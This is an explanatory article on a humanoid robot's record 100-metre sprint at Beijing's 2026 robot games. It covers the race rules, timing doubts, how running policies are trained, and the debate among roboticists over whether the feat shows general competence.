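# Why roboticists played down a humanoid robot's 8.64-second 100 metres

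## The robot, the races and the times

On 26 August 2026 a humanoid robot named Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds on an indoor track in Beijing. The human world record, which Usain Bolt set in Berlin in 2009, is 9.58 seconds. The robot comes from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, usually called X-Humanoid. It won the last race of the second World Humanoid Robot Games with this run, then crashed into a padded barrier behind the finish line.

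Many roboticists saw the result as good engineering but weak evidence that humanoids are becoming generally capable or useful. Others think the record matters more than that. Judging between these views requires some facts about the event, the robot and the timing, and a few widely repeated figures need correcting.

### The Games and their running rules

The Games ran from 22 to 26 August 2026 in the National Speed Skating Oval, which Beijing built for the 2022 Winter Olympics. The city government organised the Games with the state broadcaster China Media Group and two robotics bodies, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). A week before the opening, Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), a preview on the city's website, reported that teams had registered 2,056 robots. There were 666 teams, up from 280 the year before, and 51 events, up from 26.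 Thirty were sports and other contests such as dancing. The other 21 were "scenario-based", meaning that robots attempted tasks in settings such as hotels and emergency scenes. On the closing day, Jiang and Baptista reported for the news agency Reuters that most of the teams were Chinese.

The fullest statement of the running rules is the organising committee's rulebook for the first Games, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (世界人形机器人运动会组委会, 2025). A team could enter a robot that it had built, bought or rented. The robot had to carry its own power source and trail no cables. It started from a standing position, with both feet on the ground until the gun, and its time stopped when any part of its torso reached the finish line (head, neck and limbs did not count). Robots raced in every other lane, with the empty lanes as buffers. A robot that left its lane received a five-second penalty only if it got in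 a rival's way. If a robot fell, an operator could ask the referee for permission to set it upright while the clock kept running. Teams chose between remote control and full autonomy before the race, and officials multiplied an autonomous robot's time by 0.8.

In April, Beijing Daily (2026) reported that the organisers had made full autonomy compulsory in the 100 metres for 2026. The organisers also cut the time limit for the race from three minutes to one. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that their Tokyo company entered in three running events. The rules allowed no external control after the start. An operator gave the robot a single start command just after the official start, so its official time includes that short delay. The robot, a G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree, ran the 100 metres in the small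 class, for machines up to 1.4 metres tall, while Tiangong Ultra ran in the large class. The small-class winner finished in 11.98 seconds, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026).

The robot is autonomous only in the sense that it finds and follows a marked lane without anyone steering it. This is task-specific autonomy, the ability to do one prepared task without a human operator. It is much narrower than general competence, which is the ability to handle many different tasks and situations, including unfamiliar ones. Most of the argument about the record is about this difference.

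The timing method is the least documented part of the record. The 2025 rules for the 100 metres define the finish but don't specify timing equipment. After the opening-day heat, *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint*, on the trade site humanoid.guide, pointed out that news accounts gave no timing method or start protocol. Agency reports of the final, four days later, also omitted them. The organisers publish times to a hundredth of a second, which suggests electronic timing but doesn't prove it. Still, the robot's time is 0.94 seconds faster than Bolt's, so it would remain faster even if the timing were off by a few tenths.

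The 8.64 seconds appears to be a plain clock time. If officials had still applied the old 0.8 multiplier, the robot would actually have taken 10.8 seconds, well behind Bolt. No report of the final mentions a multiplier, and one would make little sense in a race where every robot is autonomous. The logs that Inami and colleagues published are also evidence against a multiplier. Their robot's official time was 24.3 seconds, an average of 4.1 metres per second. Its onboard speed estimate, which tended to read low, averaged 4.26 metres per second between the 5th and 22nd seconds. If the official time had been adjusted, the robot would have run for about 30 seconds at 3.3 metres per second, which does not fit the log. So the 2026 times are unadjusted in the small class, at least, and there is no sign that officials treated the large class differently.

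### The machine

X-Humanoid was founded in 2023. Its shareholders include state-owned enterprises, investment funds, the AI company Baidu and the robotics unit of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, as Baptista, Wang and Diviggiano reported for Reuters. Before it took up sprinting, Tiangong Ultra won the first half marathon for humanoid robots, held in Beijing in April 2025, in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

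The robot is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 55 kilograms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026). Electric servo motors drive its joints, and it carries force sensors, a 3D vision system and an inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration. The height and weight match those in Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) from sixteen months earlier, so they may describe the half-marathon build rather than the machine that ran the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds.

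"Tiangong Ultra" is the name of a model, not of one robot. Beijing Daily's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) credits the opening-day time to a team called Tianzhuo, while a team called Tianjiao won the final. It was not unusual for several teams to use the same model at these Games. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reported that three of the four teams in the 400-metre final used Lightning, a humanoid from the smartphone maker Honor. ("Tien Kung" is another spelling of Tiangong.) The falling times from round to round therefore show what the model could do by the end of the week, not necessarily that any one robot improved.

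### The times

Tiangong Ultra lowered the record three times in five days. Honor's Lightning had already beaten Bolt's time in a test before the opening, though not in a race. *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record at Beijing games* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites Chinese state media for that test's time of 9.32 seconds and peak speed of 14.5 metres per second. *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025) gives the 2025 result, and AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) gives the days of the 2026 races. The average speeds are 100 metres divided by the time.

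| Date | Runner | Occasion | Time | Average speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Usain Bolt | World championships, Berlin | 9.58 s | 10.44 m/s | Jiang and Baptista |
| 17 August 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | Final, first Games | 21.50 s adjusted, about 26.9 s on the clock | about 3.7 m/s | Yu |
| Reported 22 August 2026 | Honor's Lightning | Test before the Games | 9.32 s | 10.73 m/s | AsiaOne |
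| 22 August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | Preliminary heat | 9.39 s | 10.65 m/s | AP |
| 25 August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | Semifinal | 8.86 s | 11.29 m/s | Baptista and colleagues |
| 26 August 2026 | Tiangong Ultra | Final | 8.64 s | 11.57 m/s | Jiang and Baptista |

The robot averaged 11.57 metres per second over the whole distance in the final, about 11 per cent faster than Bolt's 10.44.

The 2025 row looks odd because its 21.50 seconds is an adjusted time, which most reports compare with 8.64 seconds as if both were clock times. Two remote-controlled Unitree robots finished the 2025 final in 22.08 and 24.53 seconds, and one of them crossed the line first, as the Chinese news site 环球网's *人形机器人,更快更高更强* reported. Tiangong Ultra won because its time was multiplied by 0.8 for running autonomously. Its unadjusted time was therefore about 26.9 seconds (21.50 divided by 0.8), so the winning time improved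 by roughly a factor of three in one year, instead of two and a half.

Lightning, a robot from another maker, also beat Bolt's record. It led the opening-day heat until near the finish and came second in 9.47 seconds. It ran 8.94 seconds in the same round as Tiangong Ultra's 8.86, according to 凤凰网. Two makers had reached this speed within days of each other, so the result does not depend on one lucky run or one unusual machine. Tiangong Ultra robots took both gold and silver in the final, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026).

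Some wrong times are still in circulation. AP first gave the winning time in the final as 8.84 seconds, then corrected it to 8.64, according to humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra lowers 100 meter record again to 8.64 seconds*. The corrected figure matches those from Reuters and the organisers. The 9.32-second time comes from Honor's test, not from a race by Tiangong Ultra. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives the best time of 2025 as "over 12 seconds", which is far too fast. Somebody may have mistaken the gap between the 2025 and 2026 winning times, which is roughly that long, for the 2025 time itself. The financial outlet 第一财经's *8.64秒！机器人再破百米纪录* (2026) gives the semifinal time as 8.85 seconds, while Reuters and AP give 8.86.

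### What controls the legs

A robot at this speed has to correct its balance many times in every stride, far too quickly for a person with a joystick. The program that does it is a running policy: a trained program that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. ("Policy" is the technical word for any rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does next, and has nothing to do with politics.)

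Inami and colleagues' G1 is a good example because they published how it works. Fifty times a second, its policy takes in recent proprioception (readings of the robot's joints, rotation and tilt) and the policy's own recent commands. It then sets a target position for each of 29 joints, with some extra torque at the hips and knees. A separate program finds the lane in images from a head camera and sends the policy only a forward speed and a rate of turn, not the images. Because a machine like this handles seeing the track and staying upright separately, success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

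Engineers train such a policy by reinforcement learning instead of writing it line by line. The training works by trial and error, with behaviour that earns more reward becoming more likely. The Tokyo team ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. Each robot earned reward for matching its target speed and lost some for straining its hip motors, and an attempt ended when the robot fell over. Tiangong Ultra also runs on reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to 凤凰网, though that report does not describe how X-Humanoid trained them.

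A policy can therefore learn movements that nobody designed. X-Humanoid's smaller robot, Omni, won the small-class 400 metres with its arms held up near its face. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reported that Han Gang, the company's head of motion control, said this posture emerged in training because it eased the load on the shoulder joints.

Training of this kind takes place in simulation because an untrained policy makes the robot fall constantly, and simulated falls do no damage. The finished policy then has to work on a physical robot, a step engineers call sim-to-real transfer. This can fail because no simulator models the floor, the motors and the weight of every part exactly. A common remedy is to vary the simulation. Inami and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, the weight of parts by up to 20 per cent in either direction, and the strength of the motors by up to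 10 per cent in either direction, so that the policy could not depend on any single set of values. Their robot had no race-specific body and came 13th of 74 in the small-class 100 metres.

### Who was reacting to which run

In October 2025 Wang Chuang, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, predicted that robots would outrun Usain Bolt at the next Games (Peng, 2025, *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says*). Wang reasoned that robots can improve quickly when manufacturers optimise them for one activity, such as running. The result ten months later hardly surprised people who followed the field.

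The best-known sceptical article, The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, appeared on 23 August with a headline describing roboticists as "unimpressed". It was written in response to the 9.39-second heat of the day before, and some of its expert comments predate that heat. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, was speaking about an earlier robot race in Beijing, and Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan about running a half marathon. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* was also written in response to the opening-day times, 9.39 and 9.47 seconds.

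These critics commented before the 8.64-second run, but that does little to weaken their objections. They were questioning what a race on a known course can show, and taking another three quarters of a second off the time doesn't change that. AP's report on the final includes a reaction from after the event by Jonathan Hurst, a professor of robotics at Oregon State University, who said that the measure of true progress would be humanoids working on their own for hours in warehouses and factories. The same day, Reuters quoted He Wang, founder of the Chinese robotics company Galbot, who expected the Games to give the industry "a huge boost".

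## Why many roboticists played the record down

Alan Fern of Oregon State University has spent most of his career training two-legged robots to walk. He was on the team whose robot Cassie set a Guinness World Record in 2022 by running the 100 metres in 24.73 seconds. In the New York Times report *A Chinese Robot Beat Usain Bolt's 100-Meter Record. Should We Be Impressed?*, Zhuang quoted him on Tiangong Ultra's 9.39-second heat of 22 August. Fern admired the run but didn't think it showed very much.

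His reason was that further gains come mostly from better hardware and more refined control, without any major technical breakthrough. Robot makers now have a good deal of practice at getting machines to run and jump in controlled settings. He compared this with Formula One, where people marvel at the engineering and some of it eventually reaches other vehicles, but nobody takes every faster lap for a revolution in transport. In the same way, the robot has not "surpassed humans at locomotion in any general sense". General locomotion includes coping with stairs, mud, doorways and other people, none of which were on the track.

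The analogy fits the kind of achievement this was better than it fits the size. Formula One lap times usually change by a few per cent from one season to the next, while the winning time in the robots' 100 metres fell by about two thirds in a year. The drop was so large partly because the robots of 2025 were slow. Cassie, which is little more than a pair of legs, had already run faster in 2022 than Tiangong Ultra did on the clock in 2025.

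Michael Milford, who directs the robotics centre at Queensland University of Technology, told Zhuang that the robots were "capable in very specific and somewhat contrived events". He said most of the sports at the Games don't translate directly into the mundane jobs people want humanoids to do, such as helping around the house. He thought it could take many years before robots work safely and reliably in everyday settings.

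After the final, Jonathan Hurst, who led Cassie's development, set a test of hours of unaided work in warehouses and factories. He told AP that the work should also "generate real economic value". A race of under nine seconds can't measure most of that. Hurst has a commercial interest in this test because he co-founded Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit. He also knows how hard such work is, because the company has spent much of the past two years getting Digit to work safely in a warehouse.

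People in the Chinese industry make this kind of criticism too. *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026), published by the state-linked Global Times, reported that some Chinese observers attribute it to the Western media. Yu Chao, chief executive of Lumos Robotics, thought the Games could improve hardware and give the industry a showcase, but said that "simply running and jumping does not improve efficiency." He was quoted in AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026), a Reuters report from the third day of the Games. A commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, which Zhuang quotes, also conceded that a factory robot has no need to win a sprint, but added that each gain in speed and stability could still bring robots closer to being useful.

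### The half marathon behind the harshest remarks

The Next Web's "unimpressed" article quotes Brooks and Ding and paraphrases Fern. All three sets of remarks match those in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (April 2026), which was about a different race. The Next Web's article therefore contains no roboticist's reaction to the 100 metres.

That race was the Beijing E-Town Half Marathon of 19 April 2026, which one of Honor's Lightning robots won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had recently set the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds in Lisbon, according to *Robot runner handily beats humans in half-marathon, setting new record*. A remote-controlled Lightning reportedly finished sooner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the autonomous robot won the trophy under the rules, as OKDIARIO's *A humanoid robot just beat the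 human half-marathon record by seven minutes* (2026) explains.

More than 100 teams entered, up from roughly 20 the year before. Only 38 per cent of the entries ran autonomously, and people controlled the rest remotely. Every robot ran on a dedicated course that its team had rehearsed, with a support crew following behind. Lightning also crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers stood it up again.

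Brooks told Scientific American that the event was "just a stupid publicity stunt" and likened it to racing horses against cars. He objected to the suggestion that Lightning had done what a human runner does, not to the robot's build or its time. He said that it had shown no ability to be safe around people, and that it didn't have to make sense of its surroundings because its makers had mapped the route beforehand. He also asked how many support staff and vehicles had followed the robots.

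Only some of these criticisms apply to the 100 metres. The Next Web supported Brooks with the 38 per cent figure, but that figure is not relevant to the sprint because the August rules made autonomy compulsory there. The complaint about support vehicles also applies only to a road race. Brooks's point about safety does apply to the sprint, since the robots ran down a straight, marked lane with nobody in it.

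Marathon runners usually follow a marked course on closed roads, so Brooks overstated one contrast when he said they "don't know where the track is". The important difference is that a human runner could leave the course and jog home through a crowd. Brooks said that a robot running safely in a crowd would be "amazing", and that the field was nowhere near it.

"Unimpressed" is a fair word for Brooks but a poor one for most of the others:

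- Fern called the drop from Cassie's 24.73 seconds to 9.39 in four years an "enormous achievement".
- Ding said in April that it is really hard to make robots run robustly for so long. He singled out the liquid cooling that kept Lightning's motors from overheating.
- Hurst saw the half marathon as an inflection point for global interest in robotics. He compared complaints about what the robots still can't do to looking at the first cars and objecting that they don't fly.
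- Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, doubted that useful household robots were close. But Roberts also called running 100 metres quickly in a straight line "a great engineering achievement".

These people were impressed by the engineering. They doubted that it said much about anything other than running.

### From performance to competence

Brooks has a general argument for that doubt, which he made long before the race. He distinguishes a machine's performance on a particular task from competence, the wider ability we would credit to a person who did the same thing. His example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) was chess. Programs on ordinary laptops already played better than any human, but they could not explain why a move was good, except that it led to positions where the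 opponent had worse options, and they could teach a beginner only by playing against them. A person who played that well could explain the moves and teach the beginner.

The argument starts from how we judge people. We use what a person does on one task as a cue to how well they would do on others, as Brooks wrote in a 2017 essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). This is usually reliable because human abilities tend to occur together. Anyone who can sprint 100 metres has spent years learning to walk, stop, turn and dodge with the same body and brain, so we can safely assume that a stranger who runs a fast race can also step over a bag and find the exit.

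A robot's abilities don't come bundled in this way, because its makers can build and train it for one thing. Ding described the fastest half-marathon robots as having huge hip and knee motors, lean torsos and arms just big enough for balance. Their shins and feet were light, which reduces the energy lost at each footstrike. Honor lengthened its robot's legs from about 95 centimetres in April to 1.05 metres before the Games. X-Humanoid redesigned Tiangong Ultra's torso and waist to save weight, according to AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), another Reuters report. None of this helps a robot to fold a towel, and small, light arms are probably a handicap for lifting. The training is just as narrow, because rewarding a policy only for running doesn't teach it other skills.

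So the inference that is sound for a person fails for a robot. One way to make this exact, though Brooks doesn't put it like this, is to ask how much more likely the feat is if the runner has general competence than if it lacks it:

P(fast run | general competence) ÷ P(fast run | no general competence)

The strength of the run as evidence of general competence depends on how many times more likely a generally competent runner is to achieve it than a runner without that competence. A large ratio makes the run strong evidence, and a ratio of 1 makes it no evidence at all. Few able people are fast sprinters, but practically nobody who lacks the ordinary abilities of movement could run anything like Bolt, so the ratio for people is very large. For robots it could be close to 1, because a specialised machine can make the run without any wider ability. It could even fall below 1 if building a robot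 for sprinting makes it worse at other things.

A ratio near 1 means that the sprint provides almost no evidence about how close robots are to general competence. Fern believes they are far from it, and he told Zhuang that most humanoids lack the intelligence and reliability for "messy real-world environments". That belief has to rest on how robots perform in such environments, since the race doesn't support it.

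X-Humanoid disputes the charge that it built the robot for one feat. Guo Yijie, technical director of Tiangong Ultra, told Sun and colleagues that the same robot took part in both the sprinting and the jumping events. Running needs a waist that rotates to balance the swing of the legs, while jumping needs an upper body that can pitch forward and back. According to Guo, the waist needed only slight adjustments. If so, the body is less specialised than the critics suggest. But this is the maker's own account, and sprinting and jumping both depend on short bursts of leg power, so the robot's range extends only to powerful leg movements. Guo was also talking about the hardware, which can run a separately trained policy for each event.

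### Why running looks hard and folding a towel looks easy

The mistake is easy to make because we judge difficulty by our own effort. Ding called it a cognitive bias to think that outrunning people over a half marathon is harder than folding laundry. Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford University, made the same point in Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026), the Chinese version of a report by the journal Nature. She said that everyday tasks are much harder for a humanoid than a backflip, although most people would say that folding clothes is easier.

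The roboticist Hans Moravec set out this idea in the 1980s, and roboticists now call it Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described what happened when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that did pure reasoning were performing about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. When he wrote, two computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess well enough to rank among the world's top 100 players, but the best that robotics could offer for moving the pieces was still a complex and unreliable machine.

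Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it. We overlook the older skills because every human and most animals have them, while playing chess well seems impressive because it is rare and takes effort.

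People who apply Moravec's paradox to the sprint tend to overlook that running is a kind of movement, and an ancient one. Moravec contrasted reasoning with perceiving and moving, so on a simple reading of his paradox, running should have been hard for machines, and for decades it was. His account still applies to our sense of what is difficult, which follows what is rare and tiring among people and is a bad guide to what is difficult for a machine. It doesn't explain why machines mastered running before laundry.

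Liu's explanation is that in a sprint or a backflip, the robot only has to follow a preset trajectory, with its actions and torque specified down to each thousandth of a second. This is a simplification, because a running policy like the one in the Tokyo team's G1 keeps correcting the robot's movements during the run. But the task hardly varies. The floor is flat, the lane is straight, and each stride is much like the one before, so engineers can train a policy on almost exactly what the robot will have to do. A towel, by contrast, has a different shape every time somebody drops it. The robot has to find an edge, grip it with suitable force and adjust as the cloth slips. Cloth is also hard to simulate accurately.

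Liu also said that engineers have trouble building hands with human strength and coordination, and that tools are especially awkward because they give a robotic hand so little surface to push against. In a hammering event at the Games, some robots missed the nail even though a team member wearing gloves controlled every movement.

### What a narrow feat can still show

The argument rules out only the inference from running to other abilities. A narrow feat can still be good evidence about the parts behind it. A robot that runs 100 metres in 8.64 seconds must have motors, batteries and power electronics that can deliver the power needed, and other robots can use those parts for other jobs. The run also shows that a two-legged machine can stay upright at that speed, which nobody had demonstrated before these Games and Honor's test shortly before them.

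The feat shows less about new science than about how far a known method has spread and how hard companies have pushed it. Fern thinks the technique behind Cassie, training in simulation, probably underlies robots like Lightning too. In April he put that year's progress down to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". Hurst said teams around the world can now reproduce the approach at a fraction of the cost.

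The record is also evidence of how quickly robots can improve. Sceptics should take the reasoning behind Wang Chuang's prediction seriously, because manufacturers can choose to optimise robots for laundry. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a set of household challenges for robots, such as opening a door with a round knob. He thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Within three months a robot from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 challenges, including washing a window and spreading peanut butter, according to Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected*. Laundry is therefore a risky shorthand for what robots can't do, although commentators still like it. The full title of The Conversation's October 2026 article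 *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* includes "the real test is doing the laundry".

Brooks's argument also applies to chores. A robot that folds one towel in one room has given a performance, and its makers may have trained it for that towel. Folding laundry is more useful than sprinting, but a demonstration of it would not by itself be evidence of general competence.

Brooks and Fern set out their views before the race, which counts against the suspicion that sceptics will dismiss each feat as soon as a machine achieves it. Brooks published his distinction eleven years earlier. In April, four months before the sprint, Fern described a test in which a robot is put in "a brand-new location" and asked to get through a crowded market, squeezing through tight spaces without hitting anyone. Nobody could rehearse that course, and a machine built for a single feat would almost certainly fail,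 so we would learn much more from a pass than from a faster 100 metres.

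## The case that the record matters

Guo Yijie (also known as Jack Guo), who leads the development of Tiangong Ultra, doesn't claim that the robot is ready for work. *After outrunning Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* (Baptista, 2026) reports that he compares today's humanoids to the earliest cars, because engineers first have to make the machine controllable. Guo thinks the immediate job is to make the body and its movement control stable enough for everyday use. Engineers can then pair that body with a smarter AI "brain" that handles complex tasks by itself, which he expects to take longer. This order of development would explain why a robot that can set a sprint record still can't do much else.

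The comparison with early cars leaves out the driver, who supplied all the judgement, so a car became useful as soon as its engine and steering worked. A humanoid with an excellent body and a poor brain is useful only if somebody controls it, or if the job needs hardly any judgement. Guo seems to accept this. In 新京报's *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026), an interview during the Games, he said that robots could first enter society in semi-automated form.

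Milford drew on a later part of the car's history, telling Zhuang that a self-driving car could cross a continent on highways three or four decades ago, but that such cars have only recently become safe enough for wide use. If humanoids follow that pattern, it could take decades for a physically impressive robot to become a dependable worker. Neither analogy shows how long the wait will be, but Milford's is closer to the problem that Guo leaves for later.

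### From running to going anywhere

Guo's boldest claim is that running builds general mobility. He told 新京报 that running corresponds to being able to go anywhere a person can, and jumping to being able to copy any complex movement a person can make. He considers both essential for robots in daily life. In Baptista's paraphrase, learning to run helps a robot cope better with different terrain. X-Humanoid cites Omni, which climbed the stairs of the company's headquarters in an internal test.

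According to Xinhua's *What 9.39 seconds says about human ingenuity* (2026), a commentary on the opening-day run, a running robot has to generate force, absorb repeated impacts and keep its balance while coordinating many joints. The faster it goes, the less time it has to recover from a mistake. A robot that can do all this at more than 11 metres per second should therefore have power to spare at walking pace, where a stumble develops more slowly and puts less demand on the motors.

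Zhou Di, whom China's science ministry lists in its national database of experts, made a similar argument in April about a test in which a Unitree H1 reached 10 metres per second. Zhou said that testing extreme motion helps engineers to refine balance, quick reactions and the ability to handle complex terrain (Hu, 2026, *China’s Unitree Sets 10 m/s Humanoid Robot Record; Industry Debates Practicality*). However, Unitree had removed the robot's head and hands to make it faster, which makes it harder to present the speed as a step towards useful work.

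Spare power also helps only if the running policy can use it. X-Humanoid tuned its software separately for each distance, for acceleration in the 100 metres and for cornering in the 400 and 1,500. On the morning of the final, the team tried a newly trained running program that had worked repeatedly in trials, and it failed on the competition track. The engineers may just have run out of time to adjust it. But if a program can work at a test site and fail on a running track, the claim that running prepares a robot for mud or stairs needs its own evidence. An internal test by the manufacturer is only weak evidence.

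### What competition adds

Xinhua's commentary concedes that factory robots don't need to sprint, and argues mainly that races help the people who build robots. Races give engineers clear targets, common benchmarks and visible results, and when one team reaches a higher level, the others know it is attainable. Each improvement also exposes the next weakness, and the commentary gives the example of Tiangong Ultra's slow start in the 9.39-second heat.

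The later races support the argument, because the team largely fixed the robot's slow response to the start within three days of a public race exposing it. Guo estimated that his team had cut roughly half a second from the response by the semifinal. The robot's time fell by 0.53 seconds over the same period, so nearly all of the gain may have come from setting off sooner rather than running faster. The engineers then concentrated on speed, and the robot ran the final another 0.22 seconds faster.

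Unitree, a rival and one of the industry's biggest sellers, evidently thought the record worth studying but had more pressing work than trying to beat it. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, came to the arena and took careful notes on the results, according to 封面新闻's *百米8.86秒！机器人运动会何以跑出新极限？* (2026). The company had withdrawn from some events, citing limits on staff time, new robots and testing, and said that its main effort had gone into mass-produced models. It shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, over a quarter of the world market, according to Campbell's *The Robots Cometh* (2026).

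A broader version of the argument treats the robot as evidence about the industry that made it. Global Times' *China's robots* (2026), another commentary, put the value of the Games in the supply chain behind each machine, from motors and batteries to assembly and field maintenance. It described China's advantage as its companies' ability to build, test and improve physical machines quickly. It also listed long-term reliability, of which a race of a few seconds gives little evidence, among the things China has yet to master.

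Zhou Changjiu, who heads the Asia-Pacific arm of the robot-football organisation RoboCup, defends the Games as tests. In Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), he said that the 100 metres tests speed, while a marathon also tests endurance, batteries and heat management. Football demands much more, because a robot has to recognise the ball and the other players and make its own decisions. This is a good defence of holding robot competitions, but by Zhou's account the sprint tests the least of the three.

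### Researchers who value parts of it

Researchers outside the Chinese industry have praised particular parts of the achievement. Jung Moon-hyun, a sports scientist at Chungnam National University in South Korea, told AsiaOne that it was "a remarkable advancement in technology" for humanoids to keep their balance at a speed no human can match. Two South Korean roboticists in the same report explained how electric motors and a suitable gait make this speed possible, but didn't say that this speed brings useful robots closer.

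Hurst's view of the April half marathon is the nearest thing to a defence from a leading American roboticist. He sees that race as a turning point in global interest and, according to Scientific American, thinks the field is now large enough for the hard work to begin. On this view, attention matters because it brings in money and engineers, the two things Fern had credited for the year's progress.

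Ding went further. "Hardware-wise, the limit is no longer the hardware", he said of the same race, so researchers could now concentrate on the algorithms. This is high praise for the people who build the robots' hardware, but it also weakens the case for caring about the next record. If hardware no longer holds humanoids back, making them faster won't bring them much closer to doing useful work.

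Guo would probably not go as far as Ding, since he still wants to make the body reliable. "Legs broke, waists broke," he said of earlier development, and repair crews were still fixing damaged robots between races at the Games. The two may mean different things by hardware. Ding was talking mainly about motors and cooling, and Guo about whether the whole machine lasts.

The people who make the largest claims mostly work for robot companies or run robot competitions. Han Gang, an expert in motion-control algorithms at X-Humanoid, told 新京报 that strong physical ability will help the robot "brain" develop faster, and that within a year robots will match human professionals in many areas. He didn't explain the link, but a plausible explanation is that a robot that rarely falls or breaks can spend more time practising real tasks, and so collect more of the data its AI needs. In that case, reliability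 would be the thing to measure, and speed would matter only so far as it improves reliability.

### Which premise a sceptic would deny

The favourable case needs four premises:

- A humanoid can't sprint this fast without strong, light actuators (the motors and gears that move its joints), good balance and very quick correction.
- These abilities carry over to other kinds of movement.
- Competition makes companies improve them quickly.
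- Better movement is a large part of what humanoids still need before they can do useful work.

Sceptics have little reason to dispute what sprinting demands. Most would also accept that competition speeds up progress, but only on whatever the rules reward. If timing stops at the finish line, teams have no reason to work on braking. The benefits of competition therefore justify contests in useful tasks at least as much as sprints, and the Games already included some of those contests.

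The main dispute is about what carries over from running to other tasks. Fern's Formula One comparison leaves room for some carry-over, for instance in a robot's motors, but he and Brooks deny that the ability to run brings other abilities with it.

At the Games, a joint team from Peking University and X-Humanoid won a new five-part event with Tiangong Ultra. Without an operator, the robot ran, carried a heavy object, passed things on, grasped a target and went around obstacles, all in 7 minutes and 38 seconds. So the model's body, at least, can do more than sprint. This account comes from 深圳新闻网's *百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录* (2026), which used pictures and video from UBTech, a robot maker and large shareholder in X-Humanoid. It gives no details of the objects or the course, and the team may well have trained a separate policy for each part.

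The other result is from the 4 × 100-metre relay, which X-Humanoid's team won in 4 minutes and 11.44 seconds. Global Times reported that no other team completed the race and reached the final. Four runs at the record pace would take about 35 seconds, so the relay took roughly seven times as long. Team member Shan Songjunjie said that handing over the baton was one of the biggest challenges, because large robots on preset paths could easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide. Shan valued the race for what it taught the team about acceleration, deceleration and coordination. The relay is also clear evidence that speed did not carry over to a task involving an object and a second robot.

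The premise about what humanoids still need is just as open to doubt, including among people who build robots in China. Wang Xingxing said in Xinhua's *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life* (2026) that robots need retraining for each new assignment, and he called this limited ability to generalise the industry's biggest bottleneck. A faster 100 metres would not count towards his threshold for large-scale commercial use, which he told Campbell is a robot that can carry out 80 per cent of spoken requests in a setting that is 80 per cent unfamiliar. He thought this could be two to ten years away.

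### Who gains from the record

Publicity is valuable to the companies. UBTech promoted the record, and 深圳新闻网 reported that China's foreign ministry had praised the results and that Elon Musk had shared a post about the robot's speed. Unitree, whose videos of robots doing kung fu and backflips have drawn millions of views, listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in August. Its shares rose by more than 460 per cent on the first day, which Zhuang cited as an example of how attention already benefits companies, even without proven uses. The rise doesn't show how much the videos contributed to demand for the shares.

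Officials want sales as well. Jiang Guangzhi, the head of Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, told Xinhua that he hoped robots would "get orders right after winning medals". The Chinese government put "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a physical body, into its annual work report for the first time in 2025. Local policies that support humanoids include a Beijing government investment fund of 100 billion yuan, or about 15 billion US dollars, according to 环球网. Sun and colleagues write that China's new five-year plan also names the field as a future source of economic growth.

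The state therefore helps pay for the industry. The city government and the state broadcaster helped organise the Games, and state media published the fullest written arguments for the record's importance. No independent body ratified the 9.39-second run either. Carveth pointed out in *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19* that the federation behind the event grew out of the event.

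The supporters' interests don't make their case wrong, and the critics have interests too. Brooks runs a robotics company, and Hurst co-founded one. These interests matter most for claims that depend on a manufacturer's word, as the claim about general mobility largely does, and least for what anyone can see in the race video.

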